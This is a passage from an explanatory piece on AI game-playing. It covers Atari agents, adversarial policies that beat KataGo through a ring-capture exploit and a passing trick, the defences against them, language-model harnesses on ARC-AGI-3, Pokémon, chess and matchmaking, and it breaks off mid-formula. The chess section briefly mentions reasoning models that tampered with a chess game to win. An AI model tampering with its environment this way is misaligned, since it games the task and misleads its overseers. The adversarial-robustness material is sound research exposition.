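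How a program describes the objects also matters. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such lists usually give each object's position on the screen. In Asterix, the player moves Asterix between rows to collect objects such as cauldrons. If Asterix is at (20, 50) and a cauldron is at (25, 50), he should move right. If they are at (60, 90) and (65, 90), he should do the same, but an agent that sees screen positions receives different numbers and has to learn the response again. The researchers subtracted the player's position from every object's position, which puts the cauldron at (5, 0) in both cases.

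They trained two agents on the original versions of 13 games, identical except that one used screen positions and the other used relative positions. On HackAtari's variations, the agent with screen positions lost 30% of its score, measured from the lowest possible score, while the one with relative positions lost 4%. The agent with relative positions was also better at the original games, with a human-normalised score of 1.10 against 0.54.

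This result is encouraging, and the agent achieved it without practicing on the variations. However, the agent got its object positions from the game's memory, and the researchers chose the object from which to measure the others. They therefore supplied some of the knowledge that human players bring to a game themselves. An agent that had to find the objects on the screen and work out which one it controlled would face a harder problem.

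The other obvious remedy is to vary the games during training, as researchers did with the coin in CoinRun. Until recently this was awkward with Atari games, because the originals are closed programs that run slowly by modern standards. JAXtari is a set of more than 45 Atari games that researchers rewrote from scratch so that anyone can change the rules, for instance by moving the ladders in Kangaroo or penalising punches. An agent can train on its screen images for 100 million steps in under an hour on one powerful graphics processor. *PlayTrain* (2026) uses a language model to generate games and variations on them, including clones of Atari titles with different settings, structure or appearance.

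These tools make training on variations practical, but they do not yet show how well it works on Atari. When the JAXtari researchers trained PPO agents on the original versions of 15 games and tested them on modified ones, the agents usually did worse, as agents had in the 2025 study. Training on the modified versions would probably raise those scores, but those versions would no longer be a fair test. The 2025 study warns that agents may overfit to HackAtari's own variations as the benchmark becomes popular, and recommends reserving some variations for testing.

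## Amateur wins against superhuman Go programs

Amateurs have beaten Go programs that are far stronger than any professional. The Atari agents failed after researchers had edited their games, but the amateurs made only legal moves on the ordinary board. They won by playing in a way the programs had rarely encountered.

Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019 and that many professionals and enthusiasts use for practice and analysis. Like AlphaZero, it learns from self-play and chooses moves with a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search. Its users measure search in visits, the number of positions it examines before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the best KataGo network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it used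 more than about 128 visits.

### Capture and living groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

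Players protect large groups by enclosing empty points, known as eyes. An opponent can fill an eye only when it is the group's last liberty, so a group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, or alive. A group that can't make two eyes is usually dead, even while it is still on the board, because the opponent can capture it whenever they like. Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive long before any capture takes place.

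### How the ring attack works

The best-known attack on KataGo exploits an error in this judgment. It is called the cyclic attack because it uses a group that forms a closed ring.

The attacker first places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually takes away its liberties. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no means of defence, but it plays elsewhere. Finally, the attacker fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

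For most of such a game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, long after the ring could have been saved. More search helps less than one might expect, because the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture and the network guiding the search rates the ring as safe.

### Training an opponent for one program

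A program found this attack by playing KataGo repeatedly; Wang and colleagues did not design it. The program was an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular opponent by finding its weaknesses.

The researchers started the attacker as a small network with random weights and had it play a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it run that network on any position but not inspect the weights.

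The attacker would have learned little from losing every game, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version. Once it reached the final version, they gradually increased that version's search, up to 131,072 visits.

Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning. That is at most about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later put the share at 10%. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing by the original estimate, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

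The finished attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

The attacker was otherwise a very weak Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, played it twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to the project's page *Human games*. In both games the attacker predicted Wang's replies as if he were KataGo, which put it at a disadvantage. But the researchers later let the public play it on a Go server for a month, and other novices beat it too.

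### Games that people won by hand

An attacker that can query its opponent's network has an advantage no human player has, so a better test of the weakness is whether it can be exploited without that access. The researchers first tried their attacker, unchanged, on two other strong programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to novices, especially since it was still predicting its original opponent's moves.

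People did much better, because they could adapt the idea. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He beat the strongest program then available on the server KGS, a version of KataGo, in 14 of 15 games. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would expect to beat anyone. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits.

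Other people have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. A poster in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5 kyu player, a fairly ordinary club level, who succeeded with it. That is one reported game, whereas Pelrine's results include a count of wins and losses. Together, these results make it very unlikely that the attack depends on one exact sequence of moves or on a quirk of one network.

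### The passing trick and the argument about scoring

The ring was the team's second discovery. Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass. Training the attacker took 20 days of V100 time, 0.13% of the time used to train KataGo.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed, and the computer counted the score. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which Go programs often use, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no stones of the other colour. The stray stones therefore cancelled most of KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counted in full.

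Human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily. Critics therefore considered the loss a scoring technicality and suggested that KataGo was passing as a sensible person would. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off every option that makes KataGo follow human customs. KataGo had also trained on these scoring rules, and its network receives the current rules as an input. In an online discussion, Wang added that KataGo could detect that passing lost the game, but searched too little to look that far ahead.

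The researchers have the better of this argument, since a program that loses under the rules it trained on has made a mistake. But the mistake was shallow. A modest amount of search removed it, and so did a simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. (The patch created a small weakness of its own, because in some standoffs the right move is to pass.)

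The team then repeated the training against the patched program and found the ring attack. This attack captures stones, so the argument about scoring does not apply to it.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers had never trained it to withstand this kind of opponent, so it was reasonable to hope for an easy fix. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each improved version.

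Wu had begun the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By the end of 2023, KataGo defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained a version of that attacker further, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits and 65% at 4,096.

Researchers also found an unrelated weakness, which they called the gift attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the attacker captures them by playing one stone. KataGo would normally take that stone back, but this would recreate an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The delay lets the attacker revive a dead group. The attack worked in 91% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits per move, but much less often with more search. The error is puzzling because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves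 that the repetition rule forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without that rule.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the retuned ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all of more than 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which favoured a larger, oblong ring. This attacker won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Much of its skill came from earlier attackers, and the extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

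The second defence automated this contest over nine rounds, starting with the 2022 network and the ring attacker. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved network. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. It quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, but rarely reached 100%. A new attacker that had seen none of the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final one when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the last round did better against deeper search, winning 42% even at 65,536 visits.

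The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board in small neighbouring patches, which might make a long ring hard to recognise, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retuned ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and Pelrine beat it by hand.

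The table gives the share of games each attacker won. A dash means the researchers do not give an exact figure for that combination.

| Program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retuned ring | 91% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
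| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from last round | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retuned ring | – | – | 78% |

The attackers had always searched with 600 visits, so when KataGo used 512, they might have won simply by looking further ahead. To check, Tseng and colleagues reduced the attackers' search. With only 64 visits, the three attackers that depended most on a weakly searching opponent still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

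The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the table was still losing nearly every game at 4,096 visits when the researchers stopped training it, and a similar one won only 5% of its games. Defending against known attacks also took much less compute than developing them. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's training took 282 days of V100 time and the attackers' took 5,114. A program might still become safe by training on a much larger collection of attacks, if someone finds a way to produce them with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for situations that an agent handles badly, without training an attacker.

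It is less clear how KataGo would fare today. In May 2024 its developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack because their software did not yet support them. According to the release notes for version 1.16.5, KataGo is still improving, but there seems to be no published test of a new attacker trained against its 2025 or 2026 networks. Since retrained attackers had beaten every defended version up to then, it would be surprising if the larger networks had no such weakness, though it may well be harder to find.

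### Why self-play leaves gaps

In theory, self-play should remove exactly this kind of weakness. A program that always faces itself should learn to punish its own mistakes and then to stop making them. The standard measure of how far a player falls short of this is its exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max W(π′, π) − ½

W(π′, π) is the probability that player π′ beats player π when colours are assigned at random, and the maximum is over all possible opponents. A perfect player scores 0, because nobody can beat it more than half the time. An attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

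Certain idealised forms of self-play provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but they differ from what programs do in practice. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version learns to answer rock with paper, then paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and never settles. If it trains against the full record of its past play, its overall mix of moves approaches the unexploitable one-third of each. The proof assumes that the program always finds the best reply to that record, which no one can calculate for a game as large as Go.

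Some researchers had argued that circular relationships, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer as players of a real game improve. This gave some reason to think that such relationships mattered little at the highest level. The ring attacker is a counterexample, because it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to novices.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program may explore too little when its opponent has identical habits. If both copies of KataGo rate a ring as safe, neither is likely to try surrounding it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the estimate. An outside opponent that gets no reward for playing like KataGo does not have the habit of leaving rings alone.

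KataGo's developer proposed an explanation of the error in a comment on an online essay called *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. A network can evaluate most groups by passing information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. He estimates that this simple method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better one. In a closed ring, the information can travel back to where it started, and the network may count the same liberties again. This would be shortcut learning, like the Pong agent's reliance on its opponent's paddle. He was more than 70% confident that the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings in training were the main causes.

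The vision transformer's defeat counts against the first of those causes, since that network was not convolutional, but it fits the second well. The transformer also misjudged a position on an 11-by-11 board that contained a ring of stones. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the network gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

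Self-play can also leave weaknesses that show up in ordinary games. The transformer lost one of its games against professionals after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, and its developers fixed it by manually adding positions from that opening to the training games.

Training against varied opponents might fix more of these weaknesses. DeepMind trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a league of many different players, and researchers have used other methods to approach unexploitable play in poker and Stratego. Tseng and colleagues consider such methods promising for Go but did not test them.

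### Whether superhuman means average or worst-case strength

The essay's title raises a fair question about the word "superhuman". Go players normally measure strength with Elo ratings, which give each player one number and predict results from the difference d between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 KataGo at 512 visits was more than 600 Elo points above the top-rated human, which implies that it would win about 97% of games against that person. But a single rating per player cannot represent circular results. The ring attacker beats KataGo but loses to novices, so its rating would have to be both above KataGo's and below a novice's.

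Ratings in effect describe a player's average strength against its usual opponents. Worst-case strength is how well it does against the opponent most likely to beat it. Suppose a program wins 99.9% of its ordinary games, but one opponent in a thousand uses the ring attack and beats it 97% of the time. The program's average win rate is still 99.8%, but its worst-case win rate is 3%.

Worst-case strength in this strict sense is too harsh a standard, because every human champion would also fail it. A good enough player could beat any of them nearly every time. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a test called human robustness, in which an imaginary, all-knowing observer may stop the program at any point and hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better. Losing to the ring attack counts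 as a failure because an amateur would capture the stones inside the ring, while losing to brilliant play does not, since an ordinary player could not have prevented it. None of the defended programs passed this test.

A human champion who lost a ring of stones would look for the cause and play the next game differently, whereas KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it. The variations that defeated each new defence also looked much alike to human players, who could handle all of them once they understood one. The comparison may still favour people, because nobody has trained an attacker on a million games against a frozen copy of a world champion, and such an attacker might well find an embarrassing weakness.

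It therefore makes sense to describe KataGo explicitly as superhuman on average. Getting stronger in normal play does not necessarily make a program harder to exploit. As the vision transformer trained, it became stronger in normal play but also more vulnerable to the original ring attacker.

How much KataGo's errors about rings of stones matter depends on what people use the program for. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will own each point to measure the tension in a position. That use is sensible because rings are rare in normal games and average accuracy is what matters. The errors would matter more in a tournament that let people prepare against a fixed version of KataGo, or when a student asked about a position with a ring in it. An estimate of 99% could be completely wrong in such a position, and the student would do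 better to count the liberties.

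## Language models as game players

KataGo and the Atari agents each learned one game by playing it an enormous number of times. A language model such as Claude or GPT learns mainly from text, and people can try it on almost any game. To play, it needs a harness, software that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves, and determines what information and tools it has at each turn. The same model can score close to zero with one harness and close to the maximum with another, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness.

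### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Every game is meant to be new to the player, who has to discover the rules by playing.

In the games described in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The games give no instructions about what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and that some pursue goals.

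Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes complete it, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In tu93, a maze-like game, the player has to work out how to move, how to deal with guards and how the patrols behave.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps another 55 private for testing commercial models and 55 more for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them, so practice on the public games should help less.

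### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each completed level, it is roughly:

level score = (h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for that level. Beating the baseline earns only a little extra credit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action but reasoning between moves does not. The foundation stops a model after about five times as many actions as a human usually takes, so a completed level scores at least about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

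Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%. A low score does not always mean that a model failed to work out the games, since a model that finished every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%.

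To set the baseline, the foundation paid ten members of the public to try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, it used the middle action count among those who finished, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten people completed every level.

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary, that humans reliably score above 90%. However, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it was defending its own model's score. But an average well below 100% is to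 be expected, since people who gave up on a level scored nothing for it.

### Scores from March to September 2026

When the foundation released the games, every leading model scored below 1%. In the April revision of the foundation's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by completing the first level at the human pace in about four of the 55 games and no levels in the rest.

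The original scores were slightly different. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25% when the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model was the better player.

Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month. The foundation had time to test Opus 5 on these games at only one setting for reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the new model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

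| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Official | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Private | Official | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Private | Provider Adapter | 98.6% |
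| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Private | Standard | 54.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The two headline figures for Astra used different effort settings and different harnesses. Changing only the harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 points at high effort.

### What carries over between moves

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games. They looked through its attempts and found two causes in the official harness.

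Before each move, a reasoning model writes a long private text to interpret the screen and plan, then gives a short reply with its action and perhaps some notes. The official harness kept the replies but discarded the private reasoning, so at the next move Sol had to interpret the game again using only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold at most 42 screens, while one level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions.

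A language model that plays a game from saved notes is rather like a person with severe amnesia playing from a notebook. The person might play well if they took excellent notes, but a poor result would not show that they could not understand the game.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarised old material when the history grew too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Because the model and the games were the same, this is good evidence that the official harness had lowered Sol's score. It is weaker evidence about the private games, which are harder.

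ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it. For Astra, those features compact long histories and keep reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read.

The Standard score is the one to use for comparing models from different companies and for measuring progress from Sol to Astra, which scored 7.8% and 62.7% respectively. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

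The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do when it has access to its earlier reasoning, as people do when they play. At maximum effort with this harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

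The Standard score reflects the harness as well as the model's ability. Restricting a model to its own notes is also a design choice, and it favours models that write good notes. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, possibly because without private reasoning it had to put its thinking into its replies, which the harness kept. With the Provider Adapter, even the run without private reasoning scored 96.7%.

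### Help that applies to only some games

A harness can also contain strategies for particular games, and then the score partly reflects the work of the people who built it. To test this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

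*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that specially built harnesses are a poor measure of general progress, which the uneven results support. It also concludes that models were not limited by how they received the screen and sent their moves. This second conclusion now looks too strong. The Duke harness let the model write short programs to search its history of moves, so some of its benefit may have come from better access to that history, as with Sol.

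The format of the games may matter too. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which present the situation in short strings instead of a grid. On these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test. The comparison is suggestive but limited, because it used the best runs on only five games and text could not exactly reproduce the spatial layout that some of the original puzzles depend on.

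Claims by companies that sell or promote harnesses need particular care. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for running models, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness and contrasts this with the official score of 30.16%. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. Outside developers normally have access to only the 25 public games, which are easier, and a program that replays human moves scores 100% on them. The foundation therefore never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

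### Pokémon runs

Many people first watched a language model play a long game in February 2025, when Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red. In this 1996 Game Boy game, the player explores a map, catches creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before the final battles. The harness, the software that connected Claude to the game, gave it screenshots, a place to keep notes, and tools for pressing buttons and moving around the screen.

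In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders, while an earlier model had failed to leave the house where the game begins. On the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days wandering around Mt. Moon, an early cave that most children get through in an evening. It often misread the screen, and it returned to dead ends.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, in May 2025. Its harness, built by an independent engineer named Joel Zhang, gave it considerably more help. The harness read the map and the player's position from the game's memory and supplied them as text, and the model could use separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

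The first complete run took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness. A second run with a finished harness took about 406 hours. A child might need around 30. The comparison exaggerates the difference in skill, because Gemini's hours include the time it spent generating its reasoning while the game stood still. Still, a viewer who heard only that Gemini had finished the game would not know how much it had struggled or how much help it had received.

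Knowledge from training can also mislead a model. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes the model spending many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for a cup of tea to give to a thirsty guard. Players need the tea in the 2004 remakes, but it does not exist in the original, where a drink from a vending machine is enough. Gemini's training data presumably included guides to the remakes. A child with the wrong guide might make the same mistake, but would probably give up sooner.

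By 2026, models needed less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a harness that gave it only the screen image. Strands Agents mentions that Anthropic's Fable 5 also beat FireRed from screenshots, though it did not complete all the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Sol won FireRed but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that playing games is not a single ability. Walkthroughs of FireRed have been available for more than twenty years, whereas nobody had written a guide to the private ARC-AGI-3 games. The harnesses also differed. Prior knowledge is probably not the whole explanation, because Sol also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after its training data ended, though it could have learned a good deal from writing about the first Slay the Spire.

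### Chess and other competitions

A model playing alone can take any amount of time to recover from a mistake, but an opponent can exploit the mistake immediately. In August 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a chess tournament for eight language models as the first event of its Game Arena. OpenAI's o3 won all twelve of its games, as Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports.

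The standard of play was uneven. According to the Chess.com report *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, language models had struggled to keep track of the whole board, understand how the pieces interact and make legal moves. Kimi K2 lost its match against o3 because it repeatedly failed to make a legal move. The report suggested that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had so far not shown these weaknesses, but it later lost the final to o3 4–0.

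An ordinary chess program does not make illegal moves, because its code works out which moves are legal before it chooses one. A language model that receives the game as text has to reconstruct the board from that text. A harness could remove much of this difficulty by listing the legal moves, but the result would then reveal less about whether the model can follow a game unaided. The organisers of Game Arena chose a stricter test for their rating list. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, the models had only text, with no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal, and each pair played more than 40 matches. A list based on that many games is much better evidence of relative strength than a knockout tournament. (Tools can create a different problem, as with the reasoning models that tampered with a chess game when told to win it.)

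Even o3, the winner, made elementary mistakes. In a game from the final published in The Spectator, both sides played ten moves of a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence. On move eleven, o3 advanced a pawn that had been shielding its queen, which allowed Grok's bishop to attack the queen and, behind it on the same diagonal, a rook. The Spectator's columnist suggested that the sensible openings came from memorised games and noted that serious errors tended to appear later. He also thought the play had improved hugely over a couple of years.

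The tournament ranked language models against one another. It did not show how they compared with a strong human player or whether the best chess player among them would be the best at anything else. Game Arena has since added poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players talk to find out who is secretly a werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains that Werewolf tests social deduction and poker tests how models handle risk when they cannot see their opponents' cards. In chess, both players see the whole board and have no need to talk, so it makes sense to rank the models separately for each game, as Game Arena does with Werewolf.

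### Judging one win or one failure

When a model finishes a game, people can easily mistake this for general ability. ARC-AGI-3 is less likely to mislead them than Pokémon because it uses many unfamiliar games, but even a score of 99.9% is limited evidence of general ability. The games all have fixed rules, clear endings and the same simple format, unlike most of what people have to learn. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached this.

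A high score can also come from training on many similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. When it tested Gemini 3 on one of them, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The ARC-AGI-3 test games are kept private and unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful but cannot rule out some benefit.

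The opposite mistake is to treat an early failure as a lasting limit. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need many more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. Within six months, Astra needed fewer than people did. Alberto was more cautious in July. He called Sol's 7.8% terribly low by human standards, but noted that it was about 20 times the previous OpenAI model's score and that the trend pointed to near-perfect scores by the end of the year. That happened in September with the Provider Adapter, though Astra still missed more than a third of the available score with the Standard harness.

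Retesting a model with a different harness can help show whether a failure comes from the model or the test conditions. Sol improved with a different harness, so part of its failure came from the test conditions. Firestone draws this distinction between performance and competence. Opus 4.6 still scored zero on one game with a harness that had greatly improved its results on another, which is somewhat better evidence of a weakness in the model. But this evidence covers only one model and two harnesses, and later models have since solved nearly all the games.

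## Matchmaking in online games

In many online games, software chooses who plays against whom. This matchmaking system works much like a feed ranking system. It gathers the people waiting to play as candidates, rules some out and recommends a match. Unlike a feed, which can show a popular video to everyone, it cannot give everyone a win. Most companies say they aim for even matches. They could also choose matches to keep people playing, and players have no direct way to check.

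### Skill ratings

To make even matches, the software needs an estimate of each player's skill. One option is the Elo system that Go players use, which corrects both players' ratings after each game:

r′ = r + K (S − E)

Here r is the old rating, r′ is the new one, S is the result (1 for a win and 0 for a loss), E is the predicted score, and K sets how much one game can change the rating. If K is 20, a player rated 1500 who meets one rated 1700 has a predicted score of 0.24. The weaker player gains about 15 points for a win and loses about 5 for a loss. A player who is better than their rating therefore keeps rising until they meet opponents who beat them half the time.

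*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes two later rating systems. Glicko also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and the uncertainty grows when someone stops playing. TrueSkill extends ratings to teams.

A rating is a proxy for skill, and players can exploit it. Riot Games' */dev* (2018) explains that *League of Legends*, a game between two teams of five, rates players on wins because rating them on personal statistics would encourage them to chase good statistics at the team's expense. *Call of Duty*, a series of shooting games, does rate personal performance. *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024), from its publisher Activision, describes the method and points out that a simple ratio of kills to deaths would let players lower their rating, and so get easier opponents, by killing their own characters.

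League hides the matchmaking rating and shows players a rank such as Silver or Gold. Riot says it does this because about half of all players would see their rating fall over a season even though most were improving, since everyone else was improving too. However, the rank can be a poor guide to whether a match is fair. According to GamerGuru's *League of Legends rank reset 2027* (2026), displayed ranks restart at Iron IV, the lowest, in January 2027, while the hidden ratings carry over. Two players with the same rank could then differ widely in skill.

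### Even matches, short waits and good connections

The most evenly matched opponent might be on another continent, with a slow connection, or might not be online for another hour. Activision puts connection quality first and waiting time second, and treats skill as one of several less important factors.

Every five seconds, Activision's software looks for possible matches among the people waiting. In one of the company's examples, a player better than 65% of the population can at first be matched only with players between the 55th and 75th percentiles, which excludes someone at the 50th. These limits widen the longer a player waits, and the limit on skill widens faster than the one on connection quality. An uneven match late at night may therefore be due to few people playing.

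Small differences in skill strongly affect who wins. According to Activision's figures, if eleven average players and one at the 80th percentile form two teams of six, the better player's team has a more than 70% chance of winning.

PCGamesN's *League of Legends makes queue times "a bit longer"* reports that Riot recently lengthened waits in the top ranks, where there are few suitable opponents, to make matches more even. For a similar reason, Riot does not let players block particular people from their matches. If a hundred players blocked the same top player, the software would have to look much further from everyone's skill level to fill a match.

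### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

Chen and colleagues, a group that included staff of the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA), proposed a different objective. Their engagement-optimised matchmaking chooses the pairings that minimise the number of players likely to quit. It first estimates each player's risk of quitting after a win, a loss or a draw. For a possible match between players i and j, it then calculates:

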